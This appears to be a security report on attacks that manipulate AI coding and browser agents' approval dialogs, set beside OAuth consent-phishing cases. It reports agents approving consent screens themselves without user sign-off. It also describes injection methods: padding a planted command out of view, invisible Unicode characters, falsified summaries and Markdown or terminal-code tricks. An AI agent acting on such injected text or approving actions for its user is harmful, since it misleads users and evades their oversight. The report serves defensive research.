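# Attacks that manipulate what AI agents show people when asking for approval

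## What an approval dialog is supposed to guarantee

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the software around the model carries them out. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor run commands on a developer's computer, install packages, edit files and publish changes to shared projects. Browser agents open pages, fill in forms and send messages from a person's own accounts. Because some of these actions do damage that nobody can undo, many agents ask a person before taking a risky one. An approval dialog is the message that asks the person to allow or refuse a specific action before it runs. Security writers call this arrangement "human in the loop".

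An approval dialog protects people only if they can tell from it what the agent is about to do. An attacker who can place text where the agent will read it can sometimes make the agent request permission for a harmful action in a way that looks routine, so the person approves it. Understanding where such an attack can succeed requires knowing how an agent goes from reading text to taking action.

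### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a text that combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's task and whatever the agent has gathered so far. It then produces either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a request to run a command or delete a calendar entry. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, executes the call and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Output from earlier rounds therefore directs later ones, so one bad document in the third round can steer every round after it. This feature of agents matters a good deal in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a nonprofit whose lists of common risks many auditors and software buyers treat as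 a baseline.

The software vendor Respan (2026) points out, in a summary of OWASP's current guidance, that instructions, user messages, retrieved documents and tool results reach a language model with no enforced boundary between them. The model gets them all as a single stream, whereas a database can tell a command from a value because programmers pass the two separately.

Indirect prompt injection exploits the missing boundary by planting text in content an agent reads, such as a web page or a GitHub issue (a fault report on a code-sharing site), to change what the agent does. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) distinguishes this from direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions straight into the prompt. For coding agents, OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists issue reports, comments on proposed changes, README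 files, error messages, release notes and fetched web pages as places where such text can appear. Anyone who can write to one of these can influence the agent, and on many public projects that includes anyone with an account.

The planted text need not look like a command. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which uses a plausible pretext to deceive people. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack to OpenAI, an email that read like a routine follow-up about staffing. It worked against ChatGPT in half of the tests, but these used only one email and one user request, so the result is weak evidence of how often injection succeeds in general.

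### What the person sees

The approval dialog comes between the model's decision to call a tool and the tool's execution. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of an OWASP document, shows the mechanism in a few lines of code. The harness keeps a list of sensitive tools. When the model calls one of them without the user's confirmation, the harness does not run the tool and instead returns the status "pending", along with the tool's name and its parameters formatted for display. OWASP allows this check to be in either the agent's own extension or the system that receives the request. For an app that writes and publishes social media posts, OWASP would put the approval step in the extension that does the posting.

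In a coding agent, four things usually meet the user's eye.

- **The command or target.** This is the text of a shell command (an instruction to the operating system), the path of a file, or in other kinds of agent a recipient or a list of items. When a user tells Google's Gemini app to delete everything on a certain Saturday, the app finds the three events in question and lists their details before it asks.
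- **A one-line description.** Claude Code adds a short summary of what the agent is trying to do. The security company Checkmarx, which disclosed the Lies-in-the-Loop attacks on approval dialogs, found that injected content can alter this line too.
- **The reasoning above it.** The agent has normally been explaining itself for some time before it asks, and that explanation is still on the screen. In Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, the only thing that separates Claude Code's dialog from the surrounding terminal text is a border one pixel thick.
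- **The answer buttons.** They allow or refuse, and some agents add a choice that allows similar actions from then on.

The description and the reasoning are narration, meaning the agent's own account of an action and its reasons. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) argues that today's coding agents show people only narration. This is a slight overstatement, since the dialogs that Checkmarx captured also show the command. But a busy reader will often find the plain English narration easier to take in than the shell command beneath it.

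### One harmless request, step by step

Most developers track versions of their files with Git, and the command `git status` lists the files that have changed since the last saved version. Suppose a developer has set a coding agent to ask for approval before running any shell command, and types "What have I changed since yesterday?"

The model reads the question and proposes an action, A, which is a tool call to run `git status` in the project folder. It also writes a sentence or two of narration, N, perhaps saying that it will check which files differ from the last saved version. The harness holds the call and shows a dialog with the command, a short description and the buttons. The display, D, is everything the person can see at this moment. The developer reads D and presses "allow". The harness then hands a command to the operating system, and what actually runs is the executed action,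 A'. Its output goes back to the model, and the loop continues.

In this case D shows A in full, N is true, and A' is the same as A. The developer did not have to check any of that, since a mistake would have cost nothing. With a dangerous command everything hangs on it, because the person never has direct contact with A. The harness builds the display out of the action and the narration, so that

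D = f(A, N),

and the person judges D, while the answer releases A'. An indirect prompt injection can change A, by getting the agent to propose something harmful, and it can change N, by getting the agent to describe the proposal as something else. Either way it has a hand in D.

### Four conditions for a meaningful approval

A "yes" to the dialog counts as consent to what the computer then does if four things hold:

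1. D shows the relevant facts of A.
2. The person can see them.
3. The person can judge them.
4. A' equals A.

The relevant facts depend on the action, but Weng gives a workable list for commands: what the command sends over the network and where, and whether it runs code fetched from the network, reads passwords or keys, permanently destroys data, gains higher privileges, or writes outside the project's folder. A shorter rule from the security consultant Christian Schneider, in *Securing Agentic AI Cheat Sheet*, is that an approval should show the exact target, the arguments and the diff, meaning the line-by-line difference between the old and new versions of a file.

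The second condition is about the screen. A fact that sits three pages up in the scroll buffer is in D only on a technicality. The third is about the person, who needs enough knowledge and context to tell whether A serves the task they set. The fourth covers the time after the click. (Weng's formal property, Consent Integrity, has similar parts but leaves the person's understanding out.)

Each kind of attack on the dialog breaks one or sometimes two of these conditions. The first fails, for example, when the dialog displays only the agent's description of a command, and that description says the command applies some editor settings when it actually downloads and runs a stranger's program. Padding breaks the second condition. The attacker gets the agent to surround the dangerous part of a command with so much harmless text that it leaves the visible area, so the person sees nothing wrong even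 though the dialog contains the whole command.

The third condition fails when the dialog is accurate and visible but the person draws the wrong conclusion from it. The command may be encoded so that few people can read it, or it may be legible but come with a false reason for running it. Consent phishing, which lures a person into granting an attacker's application access on a provider's genuine consent screen, causes the same failure, because the screen can list the requested access correctly while the person is wrong about who is requesting it.

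In attacks on the fourth condition, the person correctly understands the action described in the dialog, but that action then doesn't happen, or happens differently. For example, a symbolic link, or symlink, is a file entry that points to another file or folder. If the dialog shows a harmless file in the project and that file is a symlink, the agent writes to the link's target instead. This case could also fall under the first condition, since a better dialog would have followed the link and shown the real destination. This report counts it under the fourth, where A is the write shown in the dialog and A' is the write that takes place.

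Distinguishing these attacks matters because they need different fixes. A harness that computes D from A alone, dropping N, removes the false summary but doesn't prevent padding, where the misleading text is part of the command. Checking that A' equals A prevents a swap after approval, but it doesn't protect someone who approved the true command for a false reason.

### What the attacker controls

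The attacker controls only content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email, an issue report, or a repository the user downloads, including any symlinks in it. The attacker does not control the model, the harness or the user's machine, and running code on that machine is usually the goal. The attacker also cannot draw on the screen directly or press the approval button, and can affect what the dialog shows only through the agent.

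Weng assumes a stronger adversary, who fully controls the agent, including its reasoning, its tool calls and the bytes it writes to the terminal, and may have tampered with the model itself. This assumption is sensible for designing a defense, since a defense that stops this adversary will also stop weaker ones. But it is a poor guide to how exposed people are now, because an attack that requires this much control isn't evidence that a stranger with a GitHub account could do the same.

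Two related problems fall outside the four conditions. The first is an attack that avoids the dialog altogether. OWASP notes that many developers run coding agents with auto-accept on, so the agent acts without asking. Even with the dialogs on, some channels may never trigger one. If an app automatically loads images from the web, an image's address can carry stolen data out, which is why Gemini does not display external images at all. In such cases there is no D to misread, and the remedies are tighter permissions and a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach.

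The other problem is fatigue. Even without an attacker, a developer who has pressed "allow" forty times since lunch may press it again without looking, though the dialog is truthful, visible and easy to understand. The third condition is only that the person *can* judge the request, so approving a clear dialog without reading it is a different failure from being misled by a deceptive one. In practice the two overlap, because someone who has stopped reading is also less likely to notice a padded command.

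### Why so much rests on the answer

OWASP recommends human approval against two of the biggest risks on its list for language-model applications, prompt injection and excessive agency. For prompt injection, SC Media reports, it advises explicit user confirmation before privileged or irreversible operations. Excessive agency is OWASP's term for the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output turn into damaging actions. OWASP's example is an assistant that summarizes a person's mail. An incoming message contains an injection that makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers three ways to prevent this: use an extension that can only read mail, log in with read-only permission, or have the user review every draft and press "send". Of the three, only approval lets the assistant keep the ability to send mail, which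 partly explains why companies that sell capable agents favor it.

In the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, prompt injection is still first and excessive agency has climbed from sixth to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Ranked by incident counts alone, prompt injection would not make the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to the effort teams spend on fighting it, which is plausible, but the danger could also be smaller than practitioners believe. OWASP advises assuming that an injection will at some point get through and limiting what the model can then do.

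Google gives approval an even more prominent place. Its account of Gemini's defenses, as quoted by Checkmarx, calls human confirmation "a final safeguard against unauthorized or unintended actions" that follow from a successful injection. Google lists five product defenses: classifiers that filter out malicious content, added reminders to the model to stick to the user's task, the removal of suspicious links and images, user confirmation, and notices about attacks that the other defenses have stopped. User confirmation is the last of these that can still prevent a harmful action. Google (2026) still lists human-in-the-loop settings among the built-in controls of Workspace Studio, its tool for building office agents.

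Because approval is the last defense, a malicious request reaches the person only after the earlier defenses have missed it and the agent has adopted the attacker's instructions. The person therefore has to decide when the agent's account of what it is doing is least trustworthy. OpenAI's safeguard against data leaks from ChatGPT follows this sequence. OpenAI reports that most attacks fail because the model refuses. If the model complies, a separate mechanism detects that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Seeing the data itself is much more useful to the user than reading the agent's opinion of it.

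In December 2025, OWASP published a top ten for agents that includes an entry called "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". The entry describes confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions (OWASP, 2025).

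## OAuth consent phishing as the earlier case

Online services asked people to approve access requests well before AI agents did, and attackers learned to get those approvals by deception. Many of these requests use OAuth, a standard that lets an application use part of a person's account at a provider such as Google or Microsoft without learning the password. Tricking someone into approving an OAuth request is called consent phishing. Providers have been changing the approval step in response since at least 2017, so we can see which remedies worked and which ones attackers bypassed.

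### How an application gets access

Suppose a scheduling application wants to read someone's Google calendar.

1. The developer registers the application with the provider, supplying a name, a logo and the web address to which the provider should send users back. The provider issues an identifier.
2. The application sends the user's browser to the provider's own site, along with the identifier and a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these permissions scopes.
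3. The provider shows a consent screen that names the application and lists the permissions. The user allows or refuses.
4. If the user allows, the provider sends the browser back to the registered address with a short code. The application exchanges the code, usually together with a secret that only it holds, for an access token.
5. The application presents the token whenever it wants data. Often it also receives a refresh token, which gets it new access tokens after the old ones expire, with no user present.

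An attacker who registers an application and persuades someone to press "allow" does not need to steal that person's password or second login factor, because the resulting token works without them.

The provider draws the consent screen but fills part of it with the applicant's own entries.

| Part of the consent screen | Who chooses it |
|---|---|
| Web address of the page | Provider |
| Application's name and logo | Applicant |
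| Links to a website, terms of service and privacy policy | Applicant |
| Which permissions to request | Applicant, from the provider's list |
| Wording of each permission | Provider |
| "Verified" badge, where there is one | Provider, after a check |

*OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Registration* (Richer, 2015) specifies how applications register themselves automatically. It requires providers to treat the details an application submits as unverified claims unless they come in a signed statement, and it warns that a rogue application may copy the name and logo of a real one. A user can therefore trust the list of permissions on a genuine consent screen more than the application's name.

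### The Google Docs worm of 2017

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving emails in which someone, often a person they knew, appeared to share a document. The button in the email led to a genuine page on Google's sign-in site. There, an application that the attacker had named "Google Docs" asked for full access to the user's Gmail and contacts (Zdrnja, *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs*, 2017). A user who believed the name had no reason to click on it, which would have shown the developer's details and the real website behind the application.

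When someone pressed "allow", the application mailed the same invitation from that person's account to everyone on their contact list. A college employee commented under Zdrnja's post that the emails arrived during exam week and that some came from real students, who often submitted documents this way.

Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017) reports that the company ended the campaign within an hour. It removed the fake pages and applications and revoked the access users had granted. The worm reached fewer than 0.1 percent of users, but Gmail had at least a billion, so Business Insider's *Google says the fake Google Doc worm that went viral* put the possible number of victims at up to a million. In a statement that Fordham University (2017) reprinted, Google said the campaign had used contact information and exposed no other data. But the permission covered whole mailboxes. The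 damage stayed small because of what the attacker did with the access and how fast Google acted, not because the consent screen limited it.

### A verified badge for impostors

Microsoft shows a blue "verified" badge on the consent screens of applications whose publishers have proved their identity through its partner program. In December 2022 the security company Proofpoint found attackers who had obtained the badge by posing as real companies. Proofpoint's *The Dangerous Consequences of Threat Actors Abusing Microsoft’s “Verified Publisher” Status* describes three applications from three fake publishers. Two were named "Single Sign On (SSO)" and the third "Meeting".

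A user who opened one of these requests saw an old Zoom icon, the badge, and a publisher name almost identical to that of an existing company. The terms of service and policy links led to that company's real website. Microsoft had verified a slightly different name, which the screen did not show. In two of the cases, it granted verification one day after the attackers created the application.

All the applications requested permission to read the user's mail, and one also requested permission to send mail and read calendars. They also requested offline access, which gave the attackers refresh tokens that in most cases lasted more than a year. The people affected included finance and marketing staff, managers and executives. According to Microsoft's *Threat actor consent phishing campaign abusing the verified publisher process* (2023), the targets were mostly in the UK and Ireland, and the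 attackers used the access to copy email out of the accounts. Neither company's report gives the number of victims.

Microsoft disabled the applications, notified the customers whose users had consented, and tightened its vetting. In one respect, this case is more troubling than the 2017 worm, which a careful user could have detected by clicking on the application's name. In 2022, checking for the badge would not have exposed the fraud, because the malicious applications had it.

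### Campaigns since 2025

In early 2025 Proofpoint began tracking a group of fake Microsoft applications that posed as Adobe, DocuSign, SharePoint and RingCentral. According to Proofpoint's *Microsoft OAuth App Impersonation Campaign Leads to MFA Phishing*, the applications were mainly used to send people to a phishing page that stole their credentials. They requested very little access, so the consent screen gave people little reason to be suspicious. People who declined were still sent to the phishing page, according to *Microsoft OAuth App Impersonation Leads to MFA Phishing*, a bulletin from RH-ISAC, an information-sharing group for retail and hospitality companies.

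This happens because an OAuth provider normally sends the browser back to the application's registered address whatever the user answers. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues describe the same trick in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (2025), the internet standards document also known as RFC 9700. They recommend that providers redirect automatically only to addresses they trust.

SC Media reports that more than two dozen users in 20 organizations' Microsoft environments authorized the applications, and that the attackers took over five accounts. The security company Wiz found 19 malicious applications in an early 2025 campaign and more than 20 affected organizations across three campaigns, according to Expert Insights' *Malicious OAuth Apps Target Microsoft Entra ID Users In Phishing Campaign* (2026). One application's name used a zero in place of the letter O. The dates and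 some of the impersonated brands match Proofpoint's, so the two counts may overlap.

Attackers also still use consent phishing against individuals. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) warns that since late 2025 attackers have been messaging prominent people and their relatives and acquaintances. The attackers pose as officials, journalists or other public figures and send what looks like a link to a shared file. In earlier campaigns they posed as event planners who needed to confirm a guest's identity.

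#### CoPhish

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets customers build chatbots, which Microsoft calls agents, and hosts them on a Microsoft web address. In October 2025, Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* showed that an attacker could use such an agent as a lure, because its builder can make the "Login" button lead to any page, including the consent screen for the attacker's application. The user saw what looked like an ordinary Microsoft assistant asking for a login, then a genuine consent screen. After the user approved, the agent sent the token to the attacker from Microsoft's servers, so the user's web traffic showed no connection to the attacker.

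Datadog tested the attack on its own accounts and reports no victims. The attack used the chatbot only for its trusted web address and some automation, so it did not require a language model to be deceived or to persuade anyone. Microsoft called it social engineering and acknowledged the risk, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*.

Attackers also use AI companies' names in more ordinary phishing. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes April 2026 emails that posed as account notices about Anthropic's Claude and led to the theft of credentials and access tokens. Attackers can steal tokens without a consent screen, so these emails are better evidence of the appeal of AI brands than of a new kind of consent phishing.

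#### ConsentFix

*ConsentFix* (Jennings, 2025) describes an attack that the browser security company Push Security found in real use. Victims came from Google Search to legitimate websites that attackers had compromised, where a fake security check asked them to sign in. A genuine Microsoft page then opened, and people who had already signed in only had to select their account. The fake check then got victims to copy back a web address containing the code from step 4 of the OAuth process.

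The application requesting access was the Azure CLI, Microsoft's own command-line tool for managing its cloud. A program that runs on people's computers cannot store a secret securely, so the authorization code alone is enough to get a token. Microsoft also trusts its own applications by default in every organization, and administrators cannot block them. The victim therefore never saw or approved a request from an unfamiliar application. Strictly speaking, this is not consent phishing, because the attacker had no application of their own for the victim to approve. Push Security's *ConsentFix debrief* describes a large network of compromised sites. Jennings suggests watching for Azure CLI logins by people who are neither administrators nor developers, which can reveal an attack after the fact but does not prevent it.

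### How the countermeasures fared

Application verification was Google's first lasting response to the worm. Eight days after the outbreak, Agarwal (2017) announced in *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users* that Google would better detect misleading application names and manually review applications it considered risky, aiming to finish reviews in three to seven business days. Until the review was over, users saw an error message instead of the consent screen and could not approve anything. This addressed the defect directly, but verification protects users only if the check catches attackers, and those who passed Microsoft's check gained extra credibility from its badge.

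Reviewing every application is also impractical where any application should be able to connect to any service. AI tools are moving in that direction with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Parecki, an editor in the OAuth working group, argues in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (2026) that when registration is open and automatic, a real application and a copy of it can produce the same consent screen, and the provider cannot tell them apart. He favors identifying each application by a web address on a domain its developer controls, so that the provider can ask for extra confirmation when it has not seen the domain before. An attacker could still buy a lookalike domain or impersonate a desktop application.

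In July 2017, Google replaced the error page that had blocked unverified applications with a warning that users could dismiss. Google's *New security protections to reduce risk* (2017) presents the change as a protection for users and a convenience for developers, who could now test an application before its review. Users had to type "continue" to get past the warning, according to eWeek's *Google Strengthens Protections Against Unverified Web Apps*. Google's announcement does not report how many people heeded it. Two years later, Google (2019) returned to blocking in organizations, where new users could no longer connect unverified applications to Gmail data unless an administrator had marked the application as trusted.

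Requiring an administrator's consent takes the decision away from the person who receives the lure. Microsoft has extended this safeguard in stages, according to Datadog. In 2020 it let organizations stop users from approving unverified outside applications. In July 2025 it began requiring an administrator's approval, by default in all organizations, before an application could access all the files or sites a user can reach. Users could still give applications registered inside their own organization access to mail, chats and calendars. Microsoft announced a further change for late October 2025 that would close most of this gap.

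Datadog and Jennings both judge that these defaults have made consent phishing harder in Microsoft's business cloud. Neither measured by how much, but ConsentFix is consistent with their view, since it uses a Microsoft application to avoid these restrictions. Two gaps remain. Administrators who manage applications are exempt from the policy, and in Datadog's demonstration an administrator could approve every category of permission for a malicious application without further warning. Personal accounts of the kind the FBI describes usually have no administrator managing them.

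An organization can go further and forbid users from approving applications at all. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* advises against this because it would badly hamper people's work with outside applications.

Limits on permissions reduce the harm from a mistaken approval. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend giving each token only the privileges its application needs and restricting it, where possible, to one service. This would have helped considerably against an application that asked for access to whole mailboxes on the pretext of opening one document, provided someone other than the attacker decided what the application needed. It gave no protection against the fake applications of 2025, which needed almost no permissions because their real purpose was to redirect users.

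Revocation has worked best, at least when the provider does it centrally. Google cut off the worm for every user, and Microsoft disabled the fake publishers' applications across all its customers. Proofpoint notes that even after revocation, an application could keep reading data until its last access token expired, usually 60 to 90 minutes later.

Organizations have a harder time stopping these attacks on their own. Microsoft warns that the usual responses to a stolen account, resetting the password or requiring a second login factor, do not remove the application's access. RFC 9700 allows providers to cancel refresh tokens after a password change but does not require it. Someone therefore has to notice the grant and remove it, and Microsoft recommends that organizations with many users and applications review their grants weekly. The log entry for an approval can take 30 minutes to a day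 to appear. Petri's *OAuth Permissions in Microsoft Entra ID Enable Stealthy Corporate Email Access* recommends comparing log entries that show a new application has appeared with those that show who approved it.

### How far the comparison holds

Consent phishing and attacks on an agent's approval dialog both get a real approval from someone who holds a false belief, and the software may then do exactly what the person approved. The worm's false name misstated on the screen who was asking. The worm therefore violated the first condition for a meaningful approval, that the display shows the relevant facts, as well as the third, that the person can judge them. The FBI's cases depend more on the third condition, because the false context comes from a message the person receives before seeing the screen.

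The biggest difference is who writes the request. An attacker can choose an application's name but cannot make Google describe access to a mailbox as something harmless. A coding agent's dialog, however, may include a description written by the model that the attacker's text has just misled. RFC 9700 also requires providers to keep other websites from embedding the consent screen in a disguised page, while Checkmarx found only a thin border between Claude Code's dialog and the text around it. Removing the model's words from the dialog and giving it a protected place on the screen would be a real improvement, but it would only give an agent vendor roughly the protections Google had when the worm succeeded.

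Even describing a request clearly is harder with agents. An OAuth provider offers a fixed list of permissions and can write a clear sentence about each one in advance. Shell commands can combine in endless ways, so software has to work out what a particular command would do before it can describe it. But the agent's user set the task and can ask whether the request fits it, which gives them much more to compare the request with than someone who receives an unexpected file from a supposed journalist.

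The provider's independence also protects people only if a person looks at its consent screen. A browser agent working in the user's signed-in session can click the approve button itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) reports that agents did this in all 53 consent attacks run without defenses.

Some OAuth remedies carry over to agents better than others. Company rules that block certain agent actions even when the user approves them are a fairly close counterpart to administrator consent. Those rules would need to cover programs the agent may already run without asking, or attackers could misuse a trusted program, as ConsentFix attacks did with the Azure CLI. Central revocation, which worked best for OAuth, has no good counterpart. Instructions planted in a GitHub issue have no registration that a vendor could cancel for everyone, and withdrawing approval doesn't undo a command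 that has already deleted files or sent out a password.

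## Dangerous commands hidden inside the dialog

An attacker can use padding to push the dangerous part of a command out of view, because the model may copy much of the command from text the attacker wrote, and the dialog then has to show all of it. The best-known demonstration is in Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, published in September 2025. The company described further techniques that December. It calls this kind of attack Lies-in-the-Loop or dialog forging, meaning the use of injected content to control what an approval dialog displays.

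### The planted GitHub issue

The research started with a simpler flaw in Claude Code. When the agent checked the Git status of files in a folder, it put each file's name into a shell command without making sure the shell would treat it only as a name. The researchers created a file whose name contained a second command, and the shell ran that too. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, closed the report because the user had to approve the command first. The researchers then set out to show how easily the approval dialog could mislead a user.

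The researchers used a common workflow, a custom command recommended in Anthropic's best-practices guide. The command makes Claude Code read a GitHub issue, diagnose the problem and, with permission, test a fix. The researchers planted an issue disguised as a set of security requirements for development teams. It contained instructions for the agent to run an extra command with its Git status checks and to add a long block of text afterwards. The extra command opened the Windows calculator, a harmless stand-in for malicious code.

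When a user asked Claude Code to handle the issue, the agent proposed the combined command and asked for approval. The dialog included the whole command, but the added text was so long that the first line, which contained the calculator command, scrolled off the top of the terminal window. The user saw only the end of the added text and a prompt asking whether to proceed, and pressing Enter ran the whole command.

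Enlarging the window or scrolling up revealed the extra command, so the researchers made the added text longer and more convincing. It read like a security review that had found a critical flaw in the user's code, with a file name, a line number, a severity rating and a recommended fix. To the user, this looked like approving a repair, but the command that would run was far above the visible text.

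Claude Code may have let the command through only because opening a calculator is harmless, so Checkmarx also had it install a software package whose install script tried to give an attacker remote control of the computer. The script ran, but the remote connection failed because the test machine lacked a program it needed. This test is better evidence that the attack could do real harm, though the malicious code was inside the package and the model may never have looked at it.

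### The tests on developers

Checkmarx reports that it tried the attack on consenting developers and deceived all of them. Darren Meyer, a research advocate at the company, made the same claim in Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools* (2025). Neither account specifies how many developers took part, how the company chose them, what it told them beforehand or what task they thought they were doing.

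The company also does not report showing anyone the same command without the added text. Some of these developers might have approved it out of habit even if it had been in plain view, so we can't tell from the tests how much of the deception came from hiding the command, or how many people a better display would have protected.

The attack must also work on the model before it can reach a person. Checkmarx acknowledges that model behavior varies between runs and that it could not reproduce every result consistently. It says the attack works "surprisingly often" but gives no success rate. An attacker may not need a high success rate, since planting the same text in many projects takes little effort. According to Security Boulevard, it was unclear in September 2025 how much criminals were using the technique.

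### Text before and after the command

In the September demonstrations, a user who scrolled to the top of the dialog would see the dangerous command. In December, Checkmarx noted that an attacker could also put harmless-looking text before the command. A user who scrolled to the top would then see nothing alarming and would have to read the rest of the dialog to find the command. Checkmarx does not report testing this version separately, but it is plausible because the agent would only have to copy text into a different part of the command.

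Checkmarx recommends limiting the length of a dialog but does not consider this a substantial defense on its own. A limit that suits a large monitor may still let an attacker push a command out of view in a small terminal window, and some legitimate commands are long. The company suggests splitting long commands across several dialogs, which would make each dialog easier to read but require more approvals.

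A more precise rule is to check whether the person can see the whole request. Claude Code has moved partway toward this. Users can now scroll through dialogs that overflow the terminal, according to *Claude Code Changelog*, an unofficial copy of the product's release notes. On 18 August 2026, Anthropic (2026) stopped offering "don't ask again" when a dialog cannot fully display its contents. This limits the harm from a mistaken approval, but the user can presumably still approve the action once.

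On 30 October, Anthropic added a stricter rule for Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions, which users can go back and approve. Claude Code now refuses approval from that list if the user can't read the whole request, including when the terminal is too short to show it. The changelog doesn't mention the same rule for ordinary approval dialogs. Even when the whole request fits on the screen, users can easily miss a dangerous command in the middle of forty lines.

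The other main repair is for the agent to start a program directly through the operating system and pass it a separate list of arguments. By contrast, a shell command is a single string that can contain a program's name, its arguments, further commands and comments, so an attacker can attach a second command and a page of text to a routine status check. Checkmarx recommends starting the program directly because text inserted into an argument then stays an argument and does not run as a command. The dialog could also show each argument separately, which would make an unusual one easier to notice.

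Separating commands from arguments would probably have stopped the calculator from opening in the first demonstration. It would not have stopped the malicious package, because installing a package is a single ordinary command and the danger is in what the package contains. Developers also often want an agent to chain commands or feed the output of one into another, which usually requires a shell.

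### Spaces and invisible characters

Padding can also consist of invisible characters. Google released Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, on 25 June 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported that a malicious project could make the agent run hidden commands when a user asked what the project did.

The planted instructions were in the project's README file, deep inside the text of a standard software license. An experienced engineer would recognize the license and stop reading, while the model would process all of it. The instructions first made the agent ask to run a harmless text search. The user approved it and, expecting more searches, told Gemini CLI not to ask about the search program again during the session.

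The agent then issued a command that began with the same search program but also sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to the attacker. Gemini CLI classified the whole command as another search and ran it without asking for approval. The command also contained a long run of spaces, and the part after them did not appear on the screen, so the user saw what looked like a second routine search.

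In this attack, the faulty check let the command past the approval dialog, and the faulty display then hid what had run. The spaces helped the attacker avoid discovery but did not get the command approved, so this case is weaker evidence about misleading dialogs than it may seem.

Google fixed both defects in version 0.1.14, released on 25 July 2025. The same attack now produces a dialog that shows the full command, and the user must approve the additional programs. Tracebit also examined OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Neither appeared vulnerable, because both analyzed commands more carefully before comparing them with the list of allowed programs, and their models seemed more resistant to the injection.

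*Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes a later display flaw in Claude Code, in which tabs or invisible characters in a command could keep part of it from appearing in the approval dialog. Anthropic fixed this on 6 August 2026. The same release fixed a flaw that let specially written commands hide parts of themselves from Claude Code's automatic permission checks. Display and checking need separate fixes because software can parse a command correctly and still display it incorrectly, or the reverse.

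The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems. Some Unicode characters have no visible form, but a language model still receives them in its input. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) examines how these characters affect the screen on which people approve tools from an MCP server. The agent's software shows people the tools' names and sometimes their descriptions once, then gives the descriptions to the model on every turn.

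Rashidi tested eight ways of planting instructions in the information a server supplies about its tools. All eight got the attacker's text into the model's input, and four passed a filter that looked for suspicious wording. Only one was also invisible on the approval screen, because it used a block of Unicode characters that mainstream terminals and editors do not draw. The results were identical with three independently developed server libraries, so the problem probably does not come from a mistake in one of them. The tests traced where text went and what a screen would display, but did not measure how often a model would follow the hidden instructions or how often people would notice the visible ones.

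As a fix, Rashidi proposes an approval screen that accurately represents every byte the model receives. For example, software could show a visible marker on the screen in place of each invisible character. Deleting these characters would be simpler but would damage some ordinary text, since several of them help display emoji or control the direction of Arabic and Hebrew. Markers can warn a person that a request contains something strange without explaining what it means, and they don't help with padding made of ordinary words.

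### A falsified description

Checkmarx's December disclosure includes a dialog in which injected instructions had altered Claude Code's one-line description. A false description makes padding more effective because the one part of the dialog that people can quickly understand supports the attacker's story.

Checkmarx suggests writing the description last, using only the finished dialog, so that it reflects what the command will do. The company says it does not know how Claude Code or other agents produce these descriptions, so this is a general design suggestion rather than a tested fix.

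Writing the description last would keep out instructions from elsewhere in the conversation, but the finished dialog may still contain the attacker's padding. A language model asked to summarize a command that includes a long fake security review may summarize the review instead. Software that describes the command by fixed rules would avoid this problem, but it couldn't describe the command's purpose as fully.

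Checkmarx also proposes checking the dialog before the user sees it. The check could compare the description with the actual operation, look for suspicious patterns, or compare the command with a list of permitted ones. The company notes that the check may block legitimate work, that attackers can learn to avoid it, and that a checker using a language model is also open to prompt injection.

### Text that changes the dialog's layout

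Many agents format their output with Markdown, which uses ordinary punctuation to format headings, links and blocks of code. A dialog may use a code block to set the command apart from the explanation. If the command contains Markdown and the interface renders it, an attacker could end the code block early and change how the rest of the dialog looks.

Checkmarx tested this in Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The researchers entered the text directly rather than planting it in outside content. While Copilot Chat waited for the user's answer, it displayed the Markdown as plain characters inside the code block, so the user could see the real command. The interface turned the characters into formatting only after the user had allowed or skipped the command, when it could no longer affect the decision. The company says this case added no risk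 to the approval.

The more serious attack is hypothetical. If an agent applied the formatting before the user answered, injected text could close the block containing the dangerous command, push it out of view with a long explanation, and open a new block showing a harmless command. Checkmarx guesses that an agent with this flaw already exists or will exist, but did not find one. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports that injected content can sometimes replace dangerous commands with harmless ones, which goes beyond what the Copilot Chat test showed.

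The fix is to escape the text, which means converting formatting characters so the interface displays them literally. This would prevent injected Markdown from creating a false code block, but a long plain-text explanation would still take up the same space on the screen. Microsoft closed the report without fixing the behavior.

#### Terminal control codes

Terminals have an older formatting system called ANSI escape codes, which are sequences of characters that change colors, move the cursor or erase text. Leon Derczynski described how language models can output these codes, and Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* built on that finding to show how prompt injection could use them to attack the user's terminal.

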